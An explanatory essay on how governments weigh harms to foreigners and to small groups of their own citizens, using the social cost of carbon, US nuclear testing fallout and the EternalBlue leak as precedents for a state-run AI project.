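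The administration was still removing climate rules in autumn 2026. On September 14, Carbon Brief's *Daily Briefing* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that EPA would probably rescind its carbon standards for fossil-fuel power plants, perhaps that day. The social cost of carbon remains in some states' policies. GAO had found nine states that called for using the older worldwide figures. Pope (2026) reported in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* that in October 2026 the Virginia governor's new energy plan still referred to the measure.

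### The older rule: foreigners count for nothing

Rowell, a law professor, shows that the worldwide figure, which the government twice stopped using, was an exception to its usual practice. For decades American agencies had left foreign effects out of their cost-benefit analyses. By EPA's values at the time, a rule that saved ten lives in Buffalo, New York, was worth $87 million, but it would have been worth nothing if the ten people lived across the border in Canada.

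The US government has left out harm to foreigners even when it knew about it. American air pollution kills Canadians every year, and the two countries signed an agreement on cross-border air pollution in 1991. When EPA set its ozone standard, it acknowledged that ozone crosses borders but assigned no value to the effect on Canada.

The US government came to count carbon's harm to foreigners partly by accident. In 2008 a federal appeals court rejected a fuel-economy rule because the agency had put no value on cutting carbon emissions, a value the court said was "certainly not zero". The court did not say which countries' damage to count. Agencies came up with different figures, so the Obama administration set up an interagency group to agree on one. The group chose to count worldwide damage because emissions harm every country and no country can solve the problem alone.

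The choice could decide whether a rule looked worthwhile. Rowell's example is the Clean Power Plan, a 2014 proposal to limit emissions from power plants. EPA expected it to cost $7.3 billion and bring $30 billion in climate benefits, but the American share of those benefits, at 7% to 23%, was only $2 billion to $7 billion. Rowell's comparison leaves out the tens of billions of dollars in health benefits that EPA also expected Americans to get from cleaner air. With those included, the plan's benefits would have exceeded its cost even if foreigners were ignored. On climate benefits alone, with 14% of them at home, as in GAO's figures, the plan breaks even at a foreign weight f of only 0.12.

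### Should a government count foreigners at all?

Supporters of counting only domestic harm argue that Americans pay for American regulations, through higher prices and lower profits, and elect the government that writes them, so officials should spend that money on Americans. Clark's memo calls on agencies to "prioritize the interests of the American people". There is also a legal argument. Rowell, who is not hostile to the worldwide figure, warned that agencies had adopted it without checking whether each law they were applying let them consider harm abroad.

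Another complaint is that the government was inconsistent in valuing a Canadian's death from American carbon dioxide at $4.7 million and a Canadian's death from American ozone at nothing. It is hard to think of a principle that justifies the difference, but an agency could fix the inconsistency equally well by counting both deaths or neither.

A government's duty to its voters also doesn't determine whether it should count harm abroad. Rowell separates whose preferences count from where the harm happens. A government could consider only Americans' preferences and still count harm in Bangladesh, if Americans would pay something to prevent it. Rowell reasons that they would pay at least the value of the damage to themselves, then estimated at $3 to $9 a tonne, and at most the value of the worldwide damage, $37 a tonne. So f could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and hardly anyone had tried to measure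 it.

Climate damage abroad can also harm Americans. Resources gives the example of emissions that worsen unrest in the Middle East and send refugees to the United States, and trade can also spread foreign losses to Americans. EPA later conceded that its domestic figure for 2017 to 2020 had left out many of these effects. If they cause Americans losses equal to a tenth of the $43 of foreign damage, the domestic figure should have been $11.30 instead of $7. Even a government with an f of 0 should accept this reason for using a higher number, because it corrects D, the harm at home, and does not depend on concern for foreigners.

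### When selfishness is enough

The remaining argument is that if the United States counts the harm it does to other countries, they may do the same in return. Kotchen (2018), in *Which Social Cost of Carbon?*, works out when counting that harm makes sense for a country that cares only about itself.

In Kotchen's model each country gains from its own emissions and suffers from everybody's. Let a be the damage that one tonne does to the country itself. If it expects no reaction from the others, it should price a tonne at a, the domestic figure. If it expects them to cut γ tonnes for every tonne it cuts, it should use

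a × (1 + γ)

because each tonne it gives up now spares it the damage from 1 + γ tonnes. With GAO's figures, a is $7. If other countries match American cuts tonne for tonne, the United States should use $14, which is what it would use if it expected no reaction but had a foreign weight of 0.16. To justify the full $50 on selfish grounds, the others would have to cut about six tonnes for every American one. With Kotchen's own estimate of the American share, $4.24 out of $40, they would have to cut more than eight.

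So reciprocity supports a figure above $7, but probably well below $50. Kotchen does not estimate γ, and accepts that a country's guess about it may be wrong. Each country would still prefer that the others cut emissions.

Repetition helps with that. Suppose countries set their emissions every year, and all of them hold back until one cheats, after which everyone returns to looking after itself. Cheating brings a one-time gain g and costs the country c, its yearly benefit from cooperation, in every later year. Holding back is worthwhile if

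g × (1 − δ) / δ ≤ c

where δ is how much next year counts compared with this year. If cheating gains $10 billion and cooperation is worth $2 billion a year, δ has to be at least 0.83. Most governments could manage that if they expected to keep dealing with each other.

Cooperation may not benefit every country, however. When Kotchen simulated every country using the $40 worldwide figure, emissions fell by 22% and India gained the most, but China, South Africa and the Eurasian region ended up worse off. They would need payments from the others to join willingly.

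### Would voters ask for more?

If voters cared strongly about foreigners, politicians would have a reason to raise f even if other countries didn't reciprocate. The best-known evidence on American attitudes is discouraging, though it concerns war rather than pollution.

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war that Iran had started by attacking a US warship. The president could send troops on to Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or try to force a surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. Some respondents read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and others that it would kill 2 million. About 56% of the first group and 48% of the second preferred the bomb. Nearly 60% of each group said they would approve if the president used it.

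Someone who cares only about the number of deaths, and prefers to kill 2 million Iranians to save 20,000 Americans, values an Iranian life at less than a hundredth of an American one. Taken literally, the answers give almost half the respondents a foreign weight below 0.01, but respondents were probably not weighing deaths this way. Support fell by only eight points when the number of dead civilians rose twentyfold, which suggests that many people ignored the number. They may also have wanted to win or to punish Iran, motives that belong under the rivalry gain or a negative f. The answers are therefore a poor guide to how the same people would weigh harm to other foreigners, such as a Canadian with asthma.

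Later experiments found more restraint. *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), by Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery, repeated a version of the question about conventional bombing and asked it in different ways. Respondents strongly believed that targeting civilians is wrong, and the paper concluded that a majority would probably oppose such an attack in real life, though much depended on whether anyone raised the law or ethics. *Still Taboo?* (2021), by Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells, found that vivid information about the effects of nuclear weapons reduced support for using them.

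Voters therefore seem to care about foreigners, but their concern depends on someone describing the victims, which a government running a secret project is unlikely to do. Official rules can be stricter than public opinion. Rowell notes that the US military, in its operations, gives the safety of foreign civilians at least as much priority as that of its own personnel. But the carbon figure was also an official rule, and the weight it gave to harm to foreigners changed three times in eight years without Congress passing a law about it.

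### What reciprocity needs in the case of AI

A government that owned a frontier AI project could have selfish reasons to limit the project's danger to other countries, if those countries would limit the danger from their own projects in return. Kotchen's argument about carbon applies here too, but it assumes that every country knows what all the others have done. Kotchen leaves imperfect monitoring to later research.

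Emissions come fairly close to meeting that assumption, because outsiders can estimate them from the fuel a country burns. AI is harder to monitor, because a foreign government may be able to see a data centre by satellite but cannot see whether its staff skipped a safety test.

The condition for cooperation is easy to adapt. Suppose that others notice cheating with probability q each year, and that the cheater keeps gaining g every year until they do. Holding back is then worthwhile only if

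q ≥ g × (1 − δ) / (c × δ)

With the same $10 billion and $2 billion, and a δ of 0.95, the other states need at least a 26% chance each year of catching the cheat. An AI agreement between states would have to give them that chance to change what a selfish government does.

Cooperation also depends on governments expecting the contest to continue. In Kotchen's model, the discount factor δ includes the chance of another round. If a government thinks there is a 50% chance each year that somebody builds AGI and permanently ends the contest, its δ falls from 0.95 to about 0.48. Cooperation would then have to be worth $11 billion a year instead of $2 billion, even if governments could see everything the others did.

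The other country also needs some way to respond. China could slow its own projects if the US is cautious, or speed them up if the US is reckless. A country with no frontier AI, and nothing else that Washington wants, cannot respond this way, so γ is zero for its citizens no matter how much their government can see.

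## Nuclear weapons tests: state programmes and the people downwind

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for a government that owns a dangerous technology and develops it in a race against a rival. The United States built the first bombs in the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that supporters of a government AGI project often take as their model. By the end of 1963, the country had set off more than 200 nuclear devices in the open air. The explosions threw up radioactive debris, called fallout, that came down later, sometimes thousands of miles away. Some of it landed on American voters, some on Pacific islanders whom the United States governed but who had no vote, and some on the rest of the world.

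### Choosing where to test

The first post-war tests took place in 1946 at Bikini, an atoll (a ring of coral islands) in the Marshall Islands, which American forces had captured from Japan. *Radiological Cleanup of Enewetak Atoll*, an American report on a later clean-up, says that Bikini's small population "could be relocated easily". In 1948 testing moved to Enewetak, another atoll. Fehner and Gosling (2000), in *Origins of the Nevada Test Site*, suggest that the deciding factor may have been that only 142 people had to leave, a fifth as many as at the alternative, Kwajalein. The planners evidently gave the islanders some consideration, since they preferred to move fewer of them.

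Officials at first ruled out testing in the United States, largely because they expected it to frighten the public. David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, cited "policy and psychological considerations". In March 1949 the AEC decided that only a national emergency would justify a site at home. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August, and the Korean War, which began in June 1950, threatened to take ships and aircraft away from the Pacific tests. President Truman approved a site in Nevada in December 1950. Studies had made officials more confident about safety, but the government accepted the risk it had earlier refused mainly because testing at home now offered a greater advantage in its rivalry with the Soviet Union.

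The Atomic Energy Commission's *Report by the Director of Military Application*, from December 1950, compared three government-controlled sites by the number of people living within 125 miles in the direction fallout might drift. Nevada had the fewest. Fehner and Gosling give estimates from the summer of 1950 of 4,100 people in Nevada, more than 15,000 in New Mexico, and more than 350,000 at a site near Salt Lake City. An agency that counted its citizens' lives would make this comparison, but the AEC also passed over the coast of North Carolina, where the wind could have carried fallout out to sea. The government did not own the land there, suitable weather came less often than the averages suggested, and the coast was far from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

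According to a memorandum attached to the report, Nevada would not replace Enewetak, Amchitka in Alaska or some similarly remote site for tests whose hazards "may be beyond the limits acceptable in the United States". The AEC therefore had a stricter limit for Nevada than for the remote sites. Remoteness explains part of the difference, since a government that valued everyone equally would also explode its biggest bombs where the fewest people lived. Amchitka was also American territory, although Alaskans could not yet vote for president.

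The United States kept testing nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands after its navy's own expert had found the islands unsuitable, and their remoteness does not explain why. *The Legacy of U.S. Nuclear Testing in the Marshall Islands* (Makhijani, 2025), a report funded by Greenpeace Germany, quotes an April 1948 assessment by Rear Admiral William Parsons. Parsons concluded that the islands mostly failed the weather requirements for a test site, one of which was that the wind should not contaminate surrounding land. By then the United States had exploded less than a tenth of a megaton there (a megaton is the force of a million tons of TNT), and it went on to explode more than 108 megatons. It was the islands' trustee under the United Nations and had promised in 1947 to "protect the health of the inhabitants".

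| | Nevada | Marshall Islands |
|---|---|---|
| Years of testing above ground or under water | 1951 to 1962 | 1946 to 1958 |
| Tests | 100 | 67 |
| Total yield | about 1.1 megatons | 108.5 megatons |
| Average yield | about 11 kilotons | about 1,600 kilotons |
| Could residents vote in US elections? | Yes | No |

The Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) lists 66 tests at the two atolls. The 67th took place in the stratosphere nearby, according to Makhijani's *Summary of Health and Environmental Impacts of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2022).

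### Castle Bravo

The worst accident came on March 1, 1954, when the United States tested the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb at Bikini. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Its designers had assumed that lithium-7, the more common form of lithium in its fuel, would contribute almost nothing, but it also fuelled the reaction.

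The task force running the Bravo test knew that some winds might blow towards inhabited atolls. According to *The Bravo Accident*, it calculated that debris would take 12 to 15 hours to reach the nearest ones and would have decayed to safe levels by then, and the commander confirmed the order to fire. Fallout reached Rongelap, 110 miles away, within about six hours, and children played in the white powder. Bravo was about 700 times as powerful as the first nuclear test in 1945. After that first test, the project's head of radiation safety had recommended that nobody live within 150 miles of another test of the same size.

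The National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* reports that more than 230 people, including 28 American servicemen, had to leave three atolls after the test. The Americans had all left within about 34 hours, while most people on Rongelap waited about 50 hours, although their doses were higher. Nationality may not be the whole reason, because only the servicemen had an instrument that warned them. The people of Rongelap returned in 1957 after American officials told them it was safe, but left again in 1985 because they no longer believed it.

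By then their exposure had also become useful to the government. In 1956 an AEC advisory committee wanted to measure how much radioactivity people absorbed on Utrik, another contaminated atoll, because no such human data existed. The minutes, which Makhijani quotes, contrast the islanders with "civilized people" but call them "more like to us than the mice". Under the decision rule, harm to them now counted as both a loss with a low weight and a small gain in knowledge.

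Fallout from Bravo also hit a Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon. All 23 of its crew developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator died that September. The United States paid Japan $2 million within a year, without admitting liability. Japan was an important ally whose public was furious, so the payment fits the argument from reciprocity that foreigners count for more when their government can respond.

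### Fallout on American voters

The AEC generally tested in Nevada when the wind was blowing away from Los Angeles and Las Vegas (Makhijani, 2022, *US testing at the Nevada Test Site*). The fallout went east, over rural Nevada and Utah and then most of the country, with patches of heavy contamination as far away as New York State. The AEC counted the people within 125 miles, which left out nearly everyone the fallout would reach.

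In *Some Unintended Fallout from Defense Policy*, the economist Keith Meyers (2021) estimates how many people downwind died because of the fallout. He starts with the National Cancer Institute's estimates of how much radioactive iodine fell on each American county from the Nevada tests of 1951 to 1958. Cows ate contaminated grass, and families drank the milk within days, so the amount that fell on a county roughly indicates how much its residents swallowed. Meyers then compares death rates before and after a county's first heavy fallout with those in counties that heavy fallout had not yet reached. Deaths rose by about 0.29 a year for every 1,000 residents, or roughly 360,000 deaths over ten years. A second method, which includes lighter fallout, gives 280,000.

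Meyers's estimates are 19 to 25 times the usual total of about 14,500 deaths. That total is based on the National Cancer Institute's estimates, as Meyers reports them, of about 49,000 cases of thyroid cancer and up to 12,000 deaths from other cancers. It assumes that 5% of thyroid cases are fatal, the rate used by IEER, the research institute that Makhijani heads.

There are good reasons to doubt the higher figures. Almost 80% of Meyers's extra deaths are from causes other than cancer, and scientists know little about how such low doses could kill in other ways. The method assumes that people died in the county where the fallout reached them, although many Americans moved. In some versions of the analysis, counties with more fallout have fewer cancer deaths 16 to 20 years later, which radiation cannot explain, though this result disappears when larger counties get more weight. Two other results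 give some support to Meyers's estimate. Deaths from car accidents might have risen after fallout if these counties were just becoming unhealthier or more dangerous, but they did not, and the effect was much the same after allowing for residents' ages. The usual figure may well be too low, since it covers only cancer, but a twentyfold increase needs better biological evidence.

At $10 million a life, the loss to Americans was between $145 billion and $3.6 trillion. Meyers cites a cost of $9.4 trillion for the whole American nuclear weapons programme from 1940 to 1996, so the upper figure would add more than a third to that cost.

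Officials may have expected much less harm than the tests caused, so the size of the loss does not prove that they gave little weight to harm to their own citizens. The physicist Enrico Fermi and other experts who met in August 1950 thought that nobody would be hurt, but that some people might receive "a little more radiation than medical authorities say is absolutely safe". Fermi suggested warning residents to stay indoors and take showers. The AEC instead announced in a January 1951 handbill that there was no danger outside the bombing range, and in a 1955 pamphlet it denied that fallout was "a serious hazard to any living thing outside the test site". Meyers describes the AEC's attempts to suppress medical research, including a 1963 study of radioactive iodine in milk. The agency would have had less reason to suppress such research if it had believed the risk was negligible.

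The AEC did warn the photographic film industry about fallout, which was ruining film. After Kodak threatened to sue, the AEC gave the industry maps and forecasts of contamination so that it could buy clean materials, according to IEER. Parents buying milk received no such forecasts and did not know they had anything to complain about.

### Who received compensation

Americans who later blamed their cancers on the tests got little help from the courts. In 1984 a federal judge in Utah found the government negligent and awarded damages in ten cases. An appeals court overturned the decision in 1987, because American law shields the government from lawsuits over its policy choices. A private company could not have used that defence. A national owner can therefore escape liability even when it has plenty of money, unlike Shavell's judgment-proof company, which escapes liability because it runs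 out of money.

Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in 1990, 39 years after the first Nevada test. The law offered $50,000 to people who had lived in certain counties downwind and developed one of the listed diseases, and larger sums to uranium miners and people who had worked at the tests. It had paid out about $2.6 billion when it lapsed in June 2024. Congress revived it in July 2025, raised the payment for people downwind to $100,000, and extended it to New Mexico, where the first nuclear test had spread fallout 80 years earlier. The new law leaves out Guam, Montana and Colorado. Guam is an American territory that also received fallout and has no voting member of Congress, but Montana and Colorado have senators, so lack of a vote does not fully explain the exclusions.

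In 1986 the United States set up a $150 million fund for the Marshall Islands, under an agreement that also settled all the islanders' claims and closed American courts to them. A Nuclear Claims Tribunal in the islands decided who should receive what. Simon's *Radiation doses and cancer risks in the Marshall Islands* reports that the tribunal had made 2,046 awards for personal injury by June 2004. Its injury awards eventually totalled about $96 million, of which it paid roughly three-quarters. It also awarded about $2.3 billion for lost and contaminated land, but paid only $3.9 million of that, less than 0.2%, before the money ran out. The US government refused a request for more in 2005.

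Even so, the United States has spent more on the Marshallese than on Americans relative to the estimated number of cancers. The US government puts its total spending on the affected islands at more than $600 million. American scientists' estimates of the extra cancers among the Marshallese, collected by Makhijani, range from 170 to 500, so the spending is at least $1.2 million per cancer. The $2.6 billion paid under the American law is about $43,000 for each of the 61,000 thyroid cancers and other cancer deaths in the usual estimate. Much of the money for the islands went on cleanup and resettlement, and the islanders had some bargaining power because the United States wanted to keep its missile range at Kwajalein. Still, a government can pay foreigners quite generously after harming them without having given them enough weight beforehand to leave their homes alone.

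### Why citizens do not all count equally

So far the home weight h has been a single number. The tests suggest that it should be an average over different groups of citizens, but an average can hide how little a small group counts. If a government counts 150 million people in full and another 100,000 at a tenth of full weight, its average h is 0.9994, but the small group is still nearly unprotected.

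Selectorate theory may explain the differences. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues argue that leaders mainly want to stay in power, so they look after the people whose support they need, the "winning coalition". A dictator with $1 billion to spend and 1,000 essential supporters can give each of them $1 million. A president with the same budget who needs 50 million voters could give each only $20, and does better to buy something they all share, such as safe roads or clean air. The theory implies that leaders of democracies protect more people because those people can remove them, and that groups with no vote, or too few votes to affect the result, get little protection.

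The other nuclear powers' test sites fit the theory fairly well.

| Test site | Owner | Who lived nearby | Their political voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan | Soviet Union | Kazakh and Russian villagers | No competitive elections until 1989 |
| Maralinga and Emu Field, Australia | Britain | Aboriginal Australians | No vote in Britain, and for many none in Australian federal elections until 1962 |
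| Christmas Island, Pacific | Britain | Gilbertese islanders | Colonial subjects with no vote in Britain |
| Reggane, Algeria | France | People of the Saharan oases | A colony fighting for independence |
| Moruroa and Fangataufa, French Polynesia | France | Polynesians | French voters, but about 0.2% of the French population |
| Lop Nur, Xinjiang | China | Uyghurs and others | No competitive elections |

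The two European democracies, Britain and France, tested only overseas, while the two communist states, the Soviet Union and China, tested at home on people who could not vote them out. Geography could also explain the difference, because Britain has no desert and the Soviet Union had several. The French case helps separate the two explanations. In 1960 France planned to test underground in an old mine in Corsica, but protests on the island made the government drop the plan within months. France instead carried out 193 tests in French Polynesia between 1966 and 1996.

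Nuclear testing at Semipalatinsk ended soon after people became able to protest against it. The Soviet Union carried out more than 450 tests there from 1949, with little concern for the villages nearby. In February 1989, when censorship had loosened and the first competitive elections were weeks away, a test leaked radioactive gas. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov, a candidate in those elections, went on television to call for protests, and thousands of people joined. The last test took place that October, and Kazakhstan closed the site in 1991.

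Nevada is harder to explain than the other test sites, because the people downwind could vote and the government exposed them anyway. The economist Amartya Sen's work on famine helps to explain it. Sen observed that famines do not happen in functioning democracies with a free press. Bengal had a famine in 1943 under British rule, and tens of millions of people died in China's famine of 1959 to 1961, but India has had no comparable famine since independence. Newspapers report the first deaths, and a government that has to face an election sends food. Sen also noted that Indian democracy has done much less about chronic undernourishment, which kills more slowly and is less newsworthy.

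Fallout was more like undernourishment than famine because nobody could see it, the cancers took years to appear, and no victim could prove that a particular bomb had caused their tumour. The agency that ran the tests also had the best measurements. Voters can protect themselves only if they know what their government is doing to them, so even a democracy may give little weight to the harm a secret project does to its own people.

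### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The Manhattan Project also had to consider a worldwide harm. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of a nuclear explosion could make nitrogen in the air fuse, starting a reaction that would spread and burn the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the theoretical work, took the problem seriously enough to travel to Michigan to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, another physicist in the group, did the calculations and soon concluded that such a reaction could not happen.

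The best-known version of the argument is a report that Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote in 1946. Burning air gains energy from fusion and loses it as radiation. The fire can spread only if it gains energy faster than it loses it, so the authors calculated

safety factor = energy lost / energy gained

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" deliberately assumes that nitrogen fuses far more readily than it probably does. Even so, the lowest safety factor it reports is about 1.6, and a factor below 1 would mean disaster. That minimum occurs at a temperature no bomb of the time could produce across enough air. The report adds that the argument is complex and lacks a good experimental basis, and that more work is highly desirable. It is dated August 1946, more than a year after the first test.

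In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. By her account, the scientists had agreed to stop if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was more than about three in a million. Bethe later disputed this, insisting that ignition was impossible and that nobody had calculated such a probability.

If the threshold of three in a million (1 in 333,000) was real, it was strict. Suppose the bomb was expected to save the lives of 100,000 American soldiers, worth $1 trillion at $10 million each. With about 140 million Americans and 2.3 billion people in the world, the rule gives a limit on acceptable risk of about 1 in 1,400 for a government that counts only Americans, and 1 in 23,000 for one that counts everyone alive. The scientists would have been 14 times as cautious as the second government, perhaps because they were also thinking of everyone who would never be born.

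The Manhattan Project's study of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere is the best evidence in the nuclear record that a state project can take a worldwide harm seriously. But a handful of physicists and their managers, all of whom worked on the bomb, made the decision. The night before the first test, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would ignite the atmosphere. Neither Congress nor the other countries whose air was at stake knew about the question.

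The physicists could also have been wrong. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord compares their calculation with the one for the Castle Bravo test, which had two and a half times the expected yield because scientists had overlooked a reaction. An error of that size would have exceeded a safety factor of 1.6, although the 1946 paper already used pessimistic assumptions to guard against error. For loss of control of AI there is no comparable equation, only the judgments of experts, who disagree.

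### How alarm at home helped to end the tests

Fallout eventually became a political issue. After Bravo, newspapers reported on the Lucky Dragon, and scientists argued in public about strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in bones. From 1958 a group of scientists and residents in St. Louis collected children's baby teeth, and their first results, in 1961, showed strontium-90 rising through the 1950s. That November tens of thousands of women marched in American cities, many of them worried about their children's milk. The teeth were evidence of harm at home that did not come from the AEC, which had been missing in Nevada.

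In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. President Kennedy presented it to Americans partly as a way to protect their children from leukaemia and bone cancer, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Quartz's *US nuclear tests killed far more civilians than we knew* (2017) reported that an early draft of Meyers's paper estimated the treaty might have saved 11.7 million to 24 million American lives. That estimate is not worth much, because it depends on the same disputed link between fallout and deaths and on how much testing would otherwise have continued, but it is clear enough that the treaty saved lives.

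The treaty also protected foreigners, whether or not American voters were thinking of them. Makhijani estimates that fallout from the Marshall Islands tests alone will cause roughly 100,000 cancer deaths worldwide. Once long-lived fallout is high in the atmosphere, a government cannot shield only its own citizens from it. Even a government that gives zero weight to harm abroad will therefore reduce that harm when it cuts fallout to protect its own people.

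Public alarm alone was not enough to end testing. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union started again in September 1961 and the United States followed within two weeks. In 1962 the United States conducted 36 tests in the Pacific, all but two of them at Christmas Island and Johnston Island. The Cuban missile crisis that October gave both governments another reason to want an agreement, and they also hoped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

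The treaty also allowed testing to continue underground, so leaders could protect their voters from most of the fallout while giving up very little of the military advantage they gained from testing. The Department of Energy counts 839 underground American tests, including those held jointly with Britain, about four times as many as in the atmosphere. France and China had only recently joined the race and refused to sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974, then moved its tests underground after Australia and New Zealand had taken it to the International Court of Justice. China continued atmospheric testing until 1980.

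## EternalBlue: a secret US hacking tool and its victims abroad

EternalBlue was a secret hacking tool built by the US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and also helps to protect American government systems. The NSA lost control of the tool, and two other governments used it in attacks around the world. In the nuclear tests, by contrast, the US government caused the harm itself. AI has made the EternalBlue case more relevant, because frontier models now find thousands of software flaws and their owners have to decide whom to tell.

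### How the secret got out

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Such a flaw is most useful to spies while the software's maker doesn't know about it, because once the maker finds out, it can issue a patch that fixes the flaw for everyone who installs it. Schneier's *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities* discusses a Washington Post report that the NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years.

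A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then got hold of the tool. The NSA warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017, and a month later the group published EternalBlue online. International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack* points out that the agency never made clear to the public how dangerous the flaw could be.

On May 12, 59 days after the patch, a program called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to spread between computers, locking people's files and demanding $300 to release them. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. The Associated Press (2017) reported 300,000 computers in 150 countries. A security researcher stopped the attack that evening by activating a "kill switch" in the program.

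The United States later blamed North Korea for WannaCry. Victims had paid less than $70,000 by May 15, according to MeriTalk's *No Federal Systems Have Fallen Prey to WannaCry*. The Next Web's *US blames North Korea for global WannaCry cyberattack* (2017) puts the worldwide loss at about $4 billion but gives no source for the figure.

NotPetya followed on June 27. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) describes how Russian military intelligence hid it in accounting software that Ukrainian firms used for their taxes. The malware looked like ransomware, but its makers could not unlock the files, so paying was useless. It reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries and stopped work at ports and factories far from Ukraine.

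### American victims and foreign ones

WannaCry did its best-documented damage in England. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in the National Health Service (NHS), and locked 34 of them out of devices. It also infected 595 family doctors' practices. Five emergency departments had to send some patients elsewhere, and NHS England estimated that hospitals cancelled more than 19,000 appointments.

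The National Audit Office reported that nobody knew what the disruption to the NHS had cost. The UK government later estimated £92 million. It assumed that the NHS lost 1% of a week's care, worth £19 million, and guessed how much computer support each organisation needed, which added £73 million. In 2019 Saira Ghafur and colleagues used hospital records to value the lost hospital activity at only £5.9 million, and found no rise in deaths.

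The usual estimate of the damage from NotPetya is $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, President Trump's former homeland security adviser, confirmed for WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018). The government has not published the calculation. Crosignani and colleagues worked from company accounts. Eight large companies reported losses of about $1.8 billion, and they estimate that these companies' customers lost another $7.3 billion because deliveries and services stopped. The total of $9.1 billion is close to the White House figure, but partly by coincidence, because the study leaves out firms in Ukraine and Russia, government agencies and hospitals.

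| | American victims | Victims elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | A small number, including FedEx; no federal systems | Nearly all of the 200,000 to 300,000 computers |
| NotPetya | More than $1 billion in losses; two hospitals in Pennsylvania | Up to $9 billion in losses, with Ukraine hit hardest |

The American figure for NotPetya is from CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks*. Four American companies, Merck, FedEx, Mondelez and Nuance, account for 74% of the losses the eight companies reported. But Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites the security firm ESET's estimate that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. That cannot be 80% of $10 billion, because that would be about 7% of Ukraine's annual output. ESET sells antivirus software and can count infected computers more easily than lost sales,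 so its figure is probably a share of infections.

NotPetya also threatened American patients. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) describes how a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals lost the use of its surgery, radiology and heart care computers for about a week.

The United States escaped most of WannaCry mainly because its computers were better protected. In the White House's *Press Briefing on the Attribution of the WannaCry Malware Attack* (2017), Bossert said that differences in defences, not the attackers' intentions, explained why some countries suffered more. Russia and China were among the worst hit. In March and April, the technology agency for England's health service had told hospitals to install the patch. It had also inspected cybersecurity at 88 trusts before the attack, and none passed.

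### Who paid

The victims, their customers, their insurers and taxpayers paid for most of the damage. Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers, several of which argued that their policies did not cover NotPetya because it was an act of war. New Jersey courts sided with Merck before the parties settled in 2024.

Neither North Korea nor Russia compensated anyone. The US Department of Justice charged six Russian officers over NotPetya and other attacks, but the charges didn't recover the victims' money. When asked what consequences North Korea would face for WannaCry, Bossert admitted that the United States had little pressure left to apply.

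The NSA paid nothing either. American law lets people sue the government for some kinds of negligence, but not over claims that arise in a foreign country. When a reporter asked how far the NSA was to blame, Bossert replied, "No, not at all", and said North Korea had turned the flaw into a weapon and used it recklessly. The United States could not blame anyone else for Castle Bravo, and it paid Japan. A government whose AI model was stolen and misused could also blame whoever misused it.

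Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for "stockpiling" flaws they could not keep secret. He compared the leak to thieves stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military (quoted in Fortune, 2017). Rick Ledgett, the NSA's deputy director until April 2017, answered that software companies had made the flaws and customers had failed to install patches (*No, the U.S. Government Should Not Disclose All Vulnerabilities in Its Possession*, 2017). Ledgett is right that the NSA wasn't the only one at fault, but it had years to act on a flaw that hospitals had two months to patch.

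### How officials decide whether to keep a flaw

American officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. The process dates from about 2010, and the government published a new charter for it in November 2017, six months after WannaCry. Nobody outside the government knows whether EternalBlue went through the earlier version.

A board makes the decisions, with members from ten departments and agencies: State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce, Defense (which includes the NSA), the CIA, the White House budget office and the office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA also runs the board's secretariat. If members cannot agree, they vote. The board reviews the flaws it keeps every year.

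The charter favours disclosure unless the government has an overriding need to use the flaw. It asks officials to weigh four things:

- **Defence:** how widely people use the product, how likely attackers are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do, and whether users would install a patch.
- **Intelligence, policing and military operations:** what the flaw is worth, and whether another method would work.
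- **Business:** how revealing what the government knows would affect its relations with industry.
- **Foreign relations:** how revealing it would affect relations with other countries.

The charter covers foreign users only indirectly. Officials have to consider where people use a product, which could include a hospital in Leeds. But the charter's question about whether enough users will install a patch mentions only the US government, American businesses and American consumers. Its question about foreign relations concerns diplomatic trouble for the United States, not losses suffered by people abroad. No board member represents foreigners, although the State Department may pass on their governments' complaints. The board can also secretly warn allied governments about a flaw while keeping it from the public, which protects some officials abroad but leaves ordinary users exposed.

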